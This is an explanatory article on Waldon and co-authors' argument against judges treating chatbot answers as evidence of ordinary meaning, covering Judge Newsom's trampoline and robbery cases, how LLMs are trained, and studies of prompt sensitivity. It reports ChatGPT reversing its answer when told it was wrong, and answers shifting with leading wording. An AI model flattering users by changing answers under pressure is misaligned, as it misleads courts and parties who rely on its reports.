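# Brandon Waldon and co-authors' "Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It"

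## What is the article about, and why did a judge ask chatbots what words mean?

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025) is an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal* (volume 114, pages 115 to 183) about judges who ask chatbots what the words of a law or contract mean. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next word. Of the article's five authors, Brandon Waldon teaches linguistics and philosophy at the University of South Carolina, and the other four work at Georgetown University: Nathan Schneider in linguistics and computer science, Ethan Wilcox and Amir Zeldes in computational linguistics, and Kevin Tobia in law.

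The authors argue that judges should not rely on direct queries, which means asking a chatbot what a term ordinarily means, or whether it covers a case, and treating the answer as evidence. They also argue that judges may put chatbots to dialectical use by asking for arguments on each side, then checking and weighing those arguments themselves. The article is mostly explanation and argument, and its own experiment covers one small model and two phrases. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the article's five authors, later ran larger tests in *Prompting from the bench*. They put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models, with nine versions of each question, and compared the models' answers with those of human readers.

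Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have used chatbots to interpret law, but the article focuses on the United States. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on the Eleventh Circuit, published his questions to chatbots and their replies in two cases in 2024. He did so because of a theory that legal texts should be interpreted as an ordinary reader would understand them.

### Textualism and its tools

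Textualism is the theory that judges should interpret a law by what its text would communicate to an ordinary or reasonable reader. Justice Antonin Scalia championed it when it was a minority view. The Supreme Court now applies it in nearly every statutory case, although the justices hold somewhat different versions. Textualists presume that words carry their ordinary meaning unless the context indicates a technical one. Judge Newsom extends the same presumption to private documents such as insurance policies.

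According to Waldon and colleagues, most textualists regard ordinary meaning as at least partly a matter of fact. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during oral argument that the most useful way to determine it would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Anyone who sees meaning this way has a reason to want better tools for finding it, and the existing ones all have known faults.

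Dictionaries, the oldest of these tools, offer several definitions of a word, so the judge has to choose, and a judge who already favours one side can choose the definition that supports it. Judges also use interpretive canons, which are rules of thumb about how readers understand certain constructions. Some canons may not match how people read. Under one of these canons, "not A or B" rules out both A and B, but a group of linguists told the Supreme Court in *Campos-Chaves v. Garland* that such phrases are ambiguous and sometimes rule out only one.

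The newer tools are corpus searches and surveys. In a corpus search, the judge or an expert looks through a large database of texts to see how writers use a word. Critics object that whoever compiles the database has too much discretion over what goes in. In a survey, ordinary people say how they understand the word. Justice Neil Gorsuch cited one in a 2024 dissent, but surveys take time and money that a court deciding an ordinary case does not have.

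### Two cases in the Eleventh Circuit

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's back yard. He dug a pit, laid drainage, built retaining walls of concrete block and capped them with wood. A few years later a visitor sued, alleging that his daughter had fallen off the trampoline and struck her face on the wood. Snell's insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered only injuries arising from a listed operation, and the list read "Insured performs landscaping". The insurer argued that assembling and installing a trampoline was not landscaping.

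The trial court consulted dictionary definitions and agreed with the insurer. The appeals court reached the same result for a different reason. Branch (2024), writing for the court in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, relied on Snell's insurance application, where he had ticked "No" when asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, so the court never had to decide what "landscaping" means.

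Newsom joined that opinion in full and added a concurrence, a separate opinion that does not bind later courts, describing the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping" before the case took this turn. He found no single test in the dictionaries. A test that required natural features would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one that required an aesthetic purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep a basement dry. In photographs, the finished trampoline did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why, and he distrusted a decision made on instinct.

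At that point, half in jest, he had a law clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It described altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples including paths, fences and water features. This matched Newsom's own sense of the word. Wary of accepting the answer just because he agreed with it, he then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT said it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered yes under a broad definition and no under a narrow one, and said it was a matter of opinion. Newsom concluded that the work "just might be landscaping", and he went from ridiculing the idea of using chatbots to interpret words to "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He also came to think that the second question had been a mistake, because a chatbot, like a dictionary, should help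 with what a word means in general, and the judge should apply that meaning to the facts.

In the second case, Joseph Deleon robbed a convenience store. He asked the cashier for cigarettes, handed over $10 and, when the register opened, pointed a handgun at the cashier. He left with cash and postage stamps after about a minute. Nothing in the record shows that he touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines raise a robbery's offence level by two if the robber "physically restrained" anyone to carry out the crime or escape. The trial judge applied the increase.

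Writing for the court in *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) upheld the increase because earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions had applied it wherever a robber left the victim "no alternative but compliance". All three judges on the panel thought those decisions were wrong. In a separate concurrence, Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrained" individually, combined the definitions, and concluded that the restraint must act on the body. Newsom agreed, but he noted that no reputable dictionary he knew of defined the whole phrase, and that combining definitions fails for an expression like "white noise". He expected LLMs to help most with such phrases.

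So he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", and the reply mentioned physical force, handcuffs and straps. He then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, twice and got two slightly different answers. This unsettled him, since a printed dictionary does not change between readings. He went on to ask the free versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, using a new chat every time.

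The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found a "common core" in them: physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some object. The replies in his appendix are a little broader than that, since one of Claude's ten lists blocking a person's path, which requires neither contact nor an object. Newsom also never changed the wording of his question, so the exercise measured how much answers vary from run to run but not how much rewording would change them. The chatbots did not affect who won in either case.

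### Newsom's argument

Newsom took the answers seriously mainly because of the training data. He argued that ordinary meaning concerns how people talk, and that LLMs learn from an enormous sample of that talk, "from the highest-minded to the lowest," including novels, dissertations, gossip magazines and comment threads. He cited an estimate that one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was trained on 400 to 500 billion words. He added that LLMs are sensitive to context and can tell the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands.

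He also compared chatbots with the tools judges already have. His queries in *Snell* cost nothing, and any citizen could repeat them. He granted that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models train on, but argued that readers also know little about how editors compile a dictionary, and that judges seldom explain why they preferred one definition to another. He had at least printed his questions and the replies. He accepted that a lawyer or judge might try several models or reword a question until they got the answer they wanted. He thought chatbots "probably less vulnerable" to this than dictionaries and canons, provided the judge discloses the whole search, but Waldon and colleagues reject that comparison.

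He also acknowledged that chatbots invent facts and miss speech that never reaches the internet, which may leave out poorer and rural communities. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", the reply mentioned only the sled, although Merriam-Webster's dictionary also lists a stocking cap, a sense found chiefly in the South and Midland. He recommended trying different prompts and several models and reporting the range of results. By *Deleon* he was more confident, but he still claimed only a "valuable auxiliary role" for LLMs beside dictionaries and canons. Much of the criticism of this proposal is about whether the answers deserve even that much weight.

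### What scholars had proposed

Newsom drew on two scholarly proposals. The more ambitious, Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation* (2024), would have courts use LLMs to predict what the parties to a contract meant. It opens with the litigation after Hurricane Katrina over whether an insurance exclusion for "flood" applied to water from levees that had failed through human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and a good deal of case law, and held that the exclusion applied.

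Arbel and Hoffman used a cheaper method. They took ten models that turn text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that related texts receive similar vectors, and measured the distance between the exclusion clause and various phrases describing sources of damage. For two vectors a and b, the cosine distance is 1 − (a·b)/(|a||b|), which is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as their directions diverge. Phrases about floods were close to the clause whether the cause was natural or human, while "tears of joy" was further away. Arbel and Hoffman took this as support for the court's reading. They also conceded that the measure captures relatedness of any kind, that its results can be fragile, and that a judge must still decide what distance counts as close enough.

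Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams wrote about statutes in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024). As Newsom describes their method in *Snell*, the researcher asks a model the same question many times, such as whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, and records the percentage of yes answers. That percentage gives a degree of confidence, which a single query would not. Such a question requires the model to apply the term to the facts, and Newsom came to regard that as the wrong kind of question.

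Waldon and colleagues concentrate on Newsom's method because a judge has used and defended it, and because a lawyer new to chatbots would probably try it first. Their argument against it depends on how a chatbot produces an answer.

### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a neural network whose billions of internal numbers, its weights, are random, and show it text collected mostly from the web. At each point the network predicts the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the token that really follows and adjusts the weights to make a better prediction likelier. After trillions of such examples the network has become a good predictor. Given the words "For a long time I went to bed", it should assign a high probability to "early" and a low one to "crackers". Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities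 gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When Waldon and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model of this kind for a haiku about Georgetown's football team, it produced a line about winning contributions and a free pass to the next game, as if continuing a competition notice. GPT-4o produced a haiku. Much of the difference comes from instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on example requests paired with suitable answers. In the next stage, preference alignment, human or automated raters score the model's answers or choose the better of two, and developers adjust the model's weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

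Developers then put the finished model inside a product. When a user types a question, the software adds a system prompt, which contains developer instructions that the user does not normally see, telling the model to be helpful and balanced and to avoid offending people. It also adds the earlier turns of the conversation. Newsom realised afterwards that he had asked Claude his second question in the same chat as the first, so the first answer may have influenced the second. Filters may remove or block some output before the user sees it. Outsiders cannot fully inspect these layers, or the training data, in the commercial chatbots he used.

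The last step is sampling. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero it always picks the most likely token. At higher settings it often picks others, so the same question can get different answers even in a fresh chat. One of Newsom's clerks ran the question at temperature zero through OpenAI's developer interface and got much the same definition, with the addition that physical restraint works by physical measures "rather than verbal commands or psychological tactics".

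Newsom came to see the variation as a virtue. He reasoned that if he asked people on the street what "physically restrained" means, their answers would also differ in the details but share a core. The comparison is loose, though, because a street survey samples different people, while ten answers from one chatbot are ten samples from a single model. How much those answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting the company has chosen.

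## Why do the authors deny that a chatbot's answer is evidence of ordinary meaning?

Waldon and colleagues say the case for direct queries rests on four beliefs, which they call myths: that training data reflects natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that a chatbot can accurately summarise the patterns in its training data, and that chatbots are less biased than dictionaries and canons. The objection to the third matters most because it would apply even to a model with faultless training data.

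### Training data

Newsom's main argument was that models learn from the way ordinary people write. Thomas Lee, a former justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Jesse Egbert, a corpus linguist, had already objected that outsiders know almost nothing about which kinds of language the AI companies set out to sample. Waldon and colleagues add that some of the training data is not ordinary language.

Developers write the examples for instruction tuning themselves or generate them from templates. One early team adapted 62 existing datasets, many of which researchers had built for tasks such as translating or summarising. A public set from the AI company Hugging Face includes a trivia question about LeBron James and a request for a poem about the sun and moon. Most examples consist of one request and one reply. The data for preference alignment contains exchanges between a person and a model, or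 between two models.

Pretraining data is closer to everyday writing, but it also contains text that no person wrote. Developers collect the data from a web that contains more and more model output, and some deliberately add machine-written text because they are running short of human writing. They also include a lot of computer code, which affects how a model handles language in ways researchers cannot always predict.

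Waldon and colleagues illustrate the effect of post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, with a haiku that GPT-4o wrote and davinci-002, an older model with only pretraining, did not. The comparison shows that post-training changes what a model does with a question, but not that it changes which activities a model treats as landscaping, and the two models also differ in age and many other ways. A defender of Newsom could say that pretraining supplies the knowledge of English and that instruction tuning only teaches the model to present it as an answer. Waldon and colleagues anticipate this reply and respond that post-training also teaches judgments about language, some of them bad.

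### What post-training rewards

Their first example, from the Hugging Face set, pairs a request for paraphrases of "what we have expected" with five suggestions. Two of them, "what we have waited" and "what we have accustomed", are not good English. The second comes from HelpSteer, a dataset for which the chipmaker Nvidia had people score a model's answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The model answered a request for words that rhyme with "flung" with "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung". Only "Stung" rhymes, but the annotators gave the answer 3 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness.

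For this data, Nvidia used 200 annotators based in the United States, screened them for English, and had at least two people check each annotation. Waldon and colleagues conclude that good linguistic data is hard to get even with such precautions. Companies that keep their data private may have taken fewer precautions. Lee and Egbert warn that people outside the United States might make up most of OpenAI's raters, which would matter to a court asking about American usage.

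These examples are weak evidence about ordinary meaning. A middling score for correctness suggests that the annotators noticed something wrong with the rhymes, and neither rhyme nor grammar has much bearing on whether a word applies to a trampoline. The authors concede that they show only a few items from two public datasets and did not measure how post-training affects judgments of ordinary meaning.

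The more durable objection concerns what developers aim for. They reward answers that raters find helpful, correct and safe. A definition of "landscaping" could score well on all three without matching how most people use the word, and the post-training the authors describe includes no step that checks such a definition against usage.

### Using a word and describing its use

Waldon and colleagues would object to direct queries even if developers someday built a model for textualist judges and tuned it only on linguistic judgments that experts had verified. The answer to such a query is a metalinguistic judgment, a statement about language such as "this counts as landscaping", rather than an ordinary use of the word. The authors doubt that a model can reliably describe the patterns of use it has learned.

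People can also learn a pattern without being able to state it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) point out in *Speaking of Language* that five-year-olds form the plurals of nouns correctly without knowing what a noun is. Schneider, who also co-wrote the article, thinks Newsom's argument overlooks the difference between these two abilities.

If a chatbot does not draw on its own patterns, its answer must come from somewhere else. The web is full of dictionary definitions, textbooks and forum threads about words, and a model can imitate them. Purushothama and colleagues think chatbots probably draw on what people say about language rather than how they use it. What people say is sometimes wrong. For example, Waldon and colleagues quote a contributor to a forum for English learners who wrote that "any" should always take a singular noun, although "I have not eaten any blueberries" is good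 English. They accept that nobody knows how much such material affects a chatbot's answers. When Schneider's research group put questions from such forums to GPT-3, its answers were fluent and often accurate, though some were less accurate than the best human reply.

For direct evidence of the gap, the article relies on Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They compared two ways of finding out what a model has learned about English. In the first, they took a pair of sentences such as "Every child has studied" (S₁) and "Every child have studied" (S₂) and read the model's probabilities for both:

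difference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

A positive difference means the model is more likely to produce the grammatical sentence. In the second method, they asked the model a question, such as which of two sentences was better English, and measured the probability of each possible reply. They tested six models on four tasks, ranging from predicting the last word of a sentence to comparing whole sentences. Measuring probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking questions. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the question moved further from simple word prediction.

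Waldon and colleagues give a hypothetical based on Snell's trampoline. A model might assign a very low probability to "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment", compared with similar phrases about equally common activities, and still answer yes when asked whether "landscaping" covers such work. The low probability would suggest that writers seldom use the word that way, but the judge would see only the yes. The authors did not test whether any model behaves like this.

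Hu and Levy's study was also narrower. Their sentences had right answers, whereas the scope of "landscaping" is open to dispute. Their newest models belonged to the GPT-3.5 generation, and they left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release the probabilities. They tried three wordings of each question but gave the models no worked examples, though examples might have improved the answers. They concluded that a model may have learned a pattern even if it answers questions about it badly. Waldon and colleagues need to show instead that a good-sounding answer may not reflect the pattern. The mismatch is compatible with that, but Hu and Levy did not design their experiment to show it.

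The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of meaning, because writers may leave out a phrase either because the word does not fit or because the point is too obvious to mention.

### What newer models can do

The article says that LLMs "likely lack the abstract reasoning capabilities" to make original observations about linguistic patterns. This conflates whether models reason well about language with whether their answers reflect how people use a word.

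The evidence on reasoning has moved against the authors. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier tests, which gave poor or mixed results. Models often gave partly wrong explanations of language, though they did better on meaning than on grammar, and even GPT-4 did much worse than people on sentences that refer to themselves. *LingGym* (2025), a benchmark of 18 languages, found that models had some ability to apply abstract grammatical rules to particular sentences.

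Larger models have done better. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on sentences whose meaning depends on stress. "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" means it serves them nowhere else, while "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" means it serves nothing else there. Each of the 282 pairs came with a context that suited only one of the sentences. Small models did badly when asked to choose, but the best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, chose correctly 95.3% of the time with one wording of the question. It did considerably worse when Pasternak compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences.

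Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce capitals or bold type for stress unless the conversation already contains them, so both sentences get low probabilities and comparing them is less informative. A second experiment replaced the capitals and other usual markers with random symbols, which are even more unusual. Accuracy fell under both methods, but generally less when the model chose between the two sentences. This weakens the assumption that probabilities always reveal what a model has learned better than its answers do. It also complicates the hypothetical about "landscaping", because a phrase can be improbable because of its style.

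Accurate answers could still come from a source other than the model's patterns of use. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) looked for a link between answers and patterns in 21 open models. The models had between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, and some differed only in the random numbers they started from. The researchers reasoned that if a model can draw on its own patterns, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. One experiment covered grammar and the other the choice of the next word.

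The models were accurate under both methods, and those with at least 70 billion weights judged grammar better when asked than when the researchers compared probabilities. But the two methods often disagreed about the same sentences. On the grammar pairs where the models disagreed with each other, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of very similar models. Song and colleagues conclude that models use real knowledge about language to answer questions, but that it differs from the knowledge they use to produce text. They acknowledge that failing to find a connection does not prove there is none, and that larger commercial models, whose probabilities they could not obtain, might behave differently.

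Pasternak argues that such answers could still be valuable. A model has to interpret text as well as produce it, and its answers may reflect what it has learned about interpretation. This would help Newsom's case, since textualists care about how a reader would understand a law. But the interpretation would still be the model's, and a court would need separate evidence that ordinary readers share it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos list as an open research question whether models' statements about language match what they have learned from usage.

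Lee and Egbert object that a chatbot provides "artificial meaning", a conclusion that a machine generates, rather than empirical evidence of how people use a word. In *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a Reason blog post about their work, they say that corpus searches produce "nuanced linguistic data instead of bare, artificial conclusions". A corpus search for "landscaping" returns sentences that people wrote. A judge can count how many involve play equipment, and an opponent can dispute the count. A chatbot gives the conclusion without the sentences, and if the judge asks for its reasons, the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

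Lee and Egbert are arguing for a rival tool, corpus searches, but their distinction is still useful because it holds even if the chatbot is right. A chatbot might meet their objection by searching a corpus and showing the judge what it found, but the evidence would then be the sentences themselves, not the chatbot's opinion of them.

### Opacity and selective use

Newsom relied on full disclosure to keep judges honest, but Waldon and colleagues reply that nobody could repeat his *Deleon* exercise from what he disclosed. A chatbot's provider can change the hidden system prompt at any time, and when the article appeared, ChatGPT carried information from one chat to another unless the user chose a temporary chat. Sampling also depends on the seed, a starting value for the software's random numbers. To reproduce an answer, another person would need the same model, prompt, seed and temperature,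 and the user of a commercial chatbot may not know the seed or temperature.

Companies also replace their products and restrict access to them. Google's Bard, which Newsom consulted in *Snell*, has become Gemini. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI cut off most access to the word probabilities of one of its models. A party who wants to challenge a chatbot's answer a year later may be unable to examine the model that produced it.

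Lee and Egbert showed how much ChatGPT's answers can vary even over a short period. They asked it Newsom's trampoline question 100 times and got a plain yes 68 times. Another 18 replies said the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 said it could be under certain conditions. None was a plain no, so the replies differed mainly in how they qualified the answer. A judge who asked once could have received any of the three kinds.

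Waldon and colleagues also got ChatGPT to reverse its answer by telling it that it was wrong and asking again. This didn't surprise them, since developers train chatbots to please users, and they doubt that any judge would publish such an exchange. They think a judge can avoid both problems fairly easily. They worry more about prejudiced prompting, their term for wording a question, knowingly or not, so that the chatbot gives the answer the asker favours. Even a question that looks neutral can do this.

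Waldon and colleagues accept that judges already use their tools selectively, and add that the public cannot always consult the same sources. Someone could defend the use of chatbots on the ground that judges are already selective, but the losing side can respond more easily when the judge has used a dictionary or a corpus. Its lawyers can open the same edition and point to definitions the judge passed over, or rerun a corpus search and challenge how the judge sorted the results. They have no comparable list of the ways to word a question to a chatbot, and a judge's discarded attempts leave no public record unless the judge discloses them.

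*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes a related argument about institutions. Courts and similar bodies usually settle disputed meanings through recognisable procedures, with reasoning that others can trace and authors they can challenge. LLM answers typically lack these safeguards. In a court case, the judge still signs the opinion and a party can still appeal, but this protection is much weaker when the opinion rests on the chatbot's answer than when the judge gives independent reasons.

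A judge could avoid some of the opacity by running an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and publishing the prompt, seed and temperature. The linguist Stefan Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, proposes avoiding LLMs altogether and using models that represent words as vectors, partly because other people can replicate the results more easily. Either approach would let an opponent repeat the analysis, but the court would still have to check whether the result matches what ordinary readers understand.

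## Do chatbot answers change with the wording, differ between models and depart from what people say?

Waldon and colleagues tested whether prejudiced prompting works on the two phrases Newsom had looked up. They used Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410, a small open model from Mistral AI, with a low temperature (0.1) and a fixed seed so that anyone could reproduce the answers.

Waldon and co-authors first asked Newsom's questions word for word and got answers much like those he had received. The model described landscaping as designing and creating outdoor spaces, and its examples included walkways, retaining walls and fences. It answered that installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping", although "hardscaping" would be more accurate. It defined "physically restrained" as being held back or prevented from moving "by physical force or means".

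Waldon and co-authors then edited the questions by hand until the answers changed. For the trampoline, they only had to add "If not, what would you call it?" The model now replied that the work was "not typically considered 'landscaping' in the traditional sense" and suggested names such as "Recreational Structure Installation". For the other phrase, they asked what "kinds of meanings" ordinary English associates with it. The last of the six meanings the model listed was broader and included feeling held back "emotionally or psychologically". The authors think both pairs of answers conflict, and conclude that a judge honestly looking for ordinary meaning could reach opposite results through seemingly trivial choices of wording. They add that software for rewriting prompts could find neutral-sounding questions that produce a desired answer, with little human effort.

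The trampoline answer reversed, but the definition of landscaping hardly changed. Both replies list patios, walkways and retaining walls as landscaping, and they differ on whether a trampoline counts. Newsom had already decided that judges themselves should apply the meaning to the facts, so he could accept this result and keep asking chatbots for definitions.

The added question may also not be neutral. Waldon and co-authors say it raises the possibility of a "no" without favouring it, but it gives the model something further to say only if the answer is no, which a survey designer might call leading. Nobody put the two versions to people, whose answers can also shift with the wording, so the experiment does not show that the model is easier to sway than a human reader.

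The "physically restrained" result is weaker. A question about kinds of meanings invites a longer and looser list, and the model's reply still began with the phrase's typical meaning, being held back by physical means. A phrase can have both a core meaning and a looser one without contradiction. A feeling of being held back is also somewhat removed from the issue in *Deleon*, which was whether a robber physically restrains a cashier by pointing a gun.

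Waldon and colleagues call the exercise "a proof-of-concept demonstration of a possibly pervasive risk". They took one sample per question from one small model, and they concede that larger models may be harder to manipulate. Because they searched for wordings that changed the answer, they showed that such wordings exist but not how often a judge would use one by chance.

### Nine ways to ask the same question

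Chatbot answers vary somewhat even when the wording stays the same, as Lee and Egbert showed by asking the trampoline question 100 times. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to test many wordings and more than two phrases.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), the legal scholar Jonathan Choi took five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that wording considerably affected the results across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output. But Claude rewrote the scenario and the disputed term as well as the question, sometimes substantially, so part of the variation may come from differences in meaning.

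Purushothama and colleagues tried to vary the wording of a question while keeping its content fixed. In each of their 138 scenarios, an insurance policy defines a type of cover and the policyholder suffers a loss. One policy, for example, covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS unit. They asked whether the driver was covered, considering how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". They put such questions in nine forms to 15 models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to a 2023 version of GPT-4. They set the temperature to zero and took the probabilities of the first token as the model's judgment, so random sampling played no part.

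For each model and scenario, the nine judgments usually split into a majority and a minority. The table shows how often each of the nine forms produced a judgment that was in the minority, as a share of all 2,070 model-scenario pairs. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Purushothama and colleagues report.

| Form of the question | In the minority |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
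| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 pairings produced the same judgment under all nine forms. That figure may overstate how erratic the models are about meaning. A model that answered "yes" or "A" to every question would come out as "covered" under five forms and "not covered" under four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, from Meta, split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. Its results probably reflect a tendency to give one answer rather than an unstable understanding of insurance terms.

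Some of the forms are also hard for people, as Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge about the one that combines "disagree" with "not". Even "Is he not covered?" can be confusing, because a reply of "no" may mean either that he is covered or that he isn't. Nobody tested the nine forms on people, so there is no human consistency rate to compare with the models'.

GPT-4 gave the same answer under all nine forms of the question on only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but it gave the same answer under at least seven forms on 125. When the researchers dropped the four forms whose answers were most often in the minority, GPT-4 gave the same answer under all five remaining forms on 92 scenarios. On the other 46, a third of the total, a fairly simple change to the question reversed the answer. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer would have a good chance of finding a form that produced it.

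The models' answers also differed. Under the basic yes-or-no form, two models' answers favored coverage in every scenario, one model's in none, and GPT-4's in 77. Instruction tuning changed some models' answers sharply, and in opposite directions. Answers favoring coverage fell from 80 to none for an eight-billion-weight Llama model and rose from 39 to 131 for Google's Gemma 7B. These pairs show that post-training changes answers about what words cover, which the article's haiku comparison could not show. The change may again be a habit of saying yes or no, but that should not reassure a judge who relied on the answer.

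### What 30 readers said

The scenarios came from a survey that Waldon ran with three other researchers, *Predicting Consensus in Legal Document Interpretation* (2023). They recruited native English speakers in the United States through the online platform Prolific and asked them whether each claim was covered. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Purushothama and colleagues give the number of participants as 1,338 in one place and 1,346 in another. Each scenario received about 30 answers, and in 84 of the 138 scenarios most people said the claim was covered.

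For the comparison, Purushothama and colleagues reduced each model's judgment to one number:

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered)

Δ runs from −1, when the model puts all its probability on "not covered", to 1, when it puts it all on "covered". Waldon and co-authors then fitted a straight line between Δ and the share of people who said "covered". R² measures how much of the variation in the human answers the line accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

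GPT-4's answers matched people's most closely, with an R² of 0.60 on the basic yes-or-no question. The 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27 with any form of the question. Ministral, which Waldon and colleagues used for their own experiment, reached only 0.27, so it is a poor stand-in for the chatbots Newsom consulted. With some negated forms, the large Llama model became more likely to answer "not covered" as more people said "covered", probably because it processed the question incorrectly.

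The researchers also found that GPT-4's number predicted the human majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off. They counted GPT-4 as predicting "covered" whenever Δ was above −0.25, although a judge reading its replies would in effect have used zero. They had also picked the best of the nine forms for each model.

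Purushothama and colleagues call the relation moderate and say that an error in one scenario out of six defeats the purpose of an interpretive tool. An R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, which others might call strong. A perfect score was also out of reach, because 30 people give only a rough estimate of what the public thinks. When opinion is evenly divided, a sample that size typically misses the true share by about nine percentage points.

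In one scenario, GPT-4 differed sharply from people, and the reason is hard to identify. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Her policy covers "Escape of Water", defined as damage from water that flows suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. Only 17% of people said she was covered. GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which roughly corresponds to a probability of 92.5% for "covered" and 7.5% for "not covered".

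The prompt told GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house is an internal source. That instruction didn't address the obvious objection to Belinda's claim, which is that paint is not water. The survey simply asked people whether the policy covered the claim, so they were free to consider that objection. GPT-4 may have failed to account for the meaning of "water", or it may have answered the narrower question it was asked. Other scenarios included the same kind of instruction, so part of the gap between models' and people's answers could come from asking them different questions.

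The study has other limits, most of which Purushothama and colleagues list. The scenarios are invented, all concern insurance, and may not represent the disputes that reach a court. Fourteen of the 15 models may have seen the survey data in training, which could have inflated their scores. Apart from GPT-4, the models had either no post-training or only instruction tuning, and none of the 15 could work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers chose such models deliberately, to test Newsom's argument from the training data. The results are good evidence against the simple form of that argument but much weaker evidence about current chatbots, and the researchers say they may have underestimated what models can do.

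Every scenario also requires the model to apply a term to facts. The study does not test requests for definitions, which are harder to score because the answers can't be counted as yes or no.

### Tests of newer models

*Sense and sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up by Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers, tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios and collected new human answers. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but still fell short in matching people's answers. The follow-up used fewer question forms than the original study. If its result holds more widely, better models will make it harder to prompt shop, meaning to reword a question until the answer suits, but it will still be unclear whether the stable answer is the ordinary reader's.

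Tests on tasks other than word meaning also suggest that some models, but not all, are sensitive to wording. Double negation, which gave the older models so much trouble, is now less of a problem. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 93.1% on double negation in logic problems, and 95.4% with reasoning switched on. But reasoning also made GPT-5.4 less consistent on problems about words such as "all" and "some", which cancelled its gains elsewhere and left overall consistency across reworded problems at 86.6%. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* compares three leading models on legal tasks, with each scenario worded as an expert, a calm layperson and a distressed layperson would put it. The change in wording had almost no effect on at least one model but affected others more.

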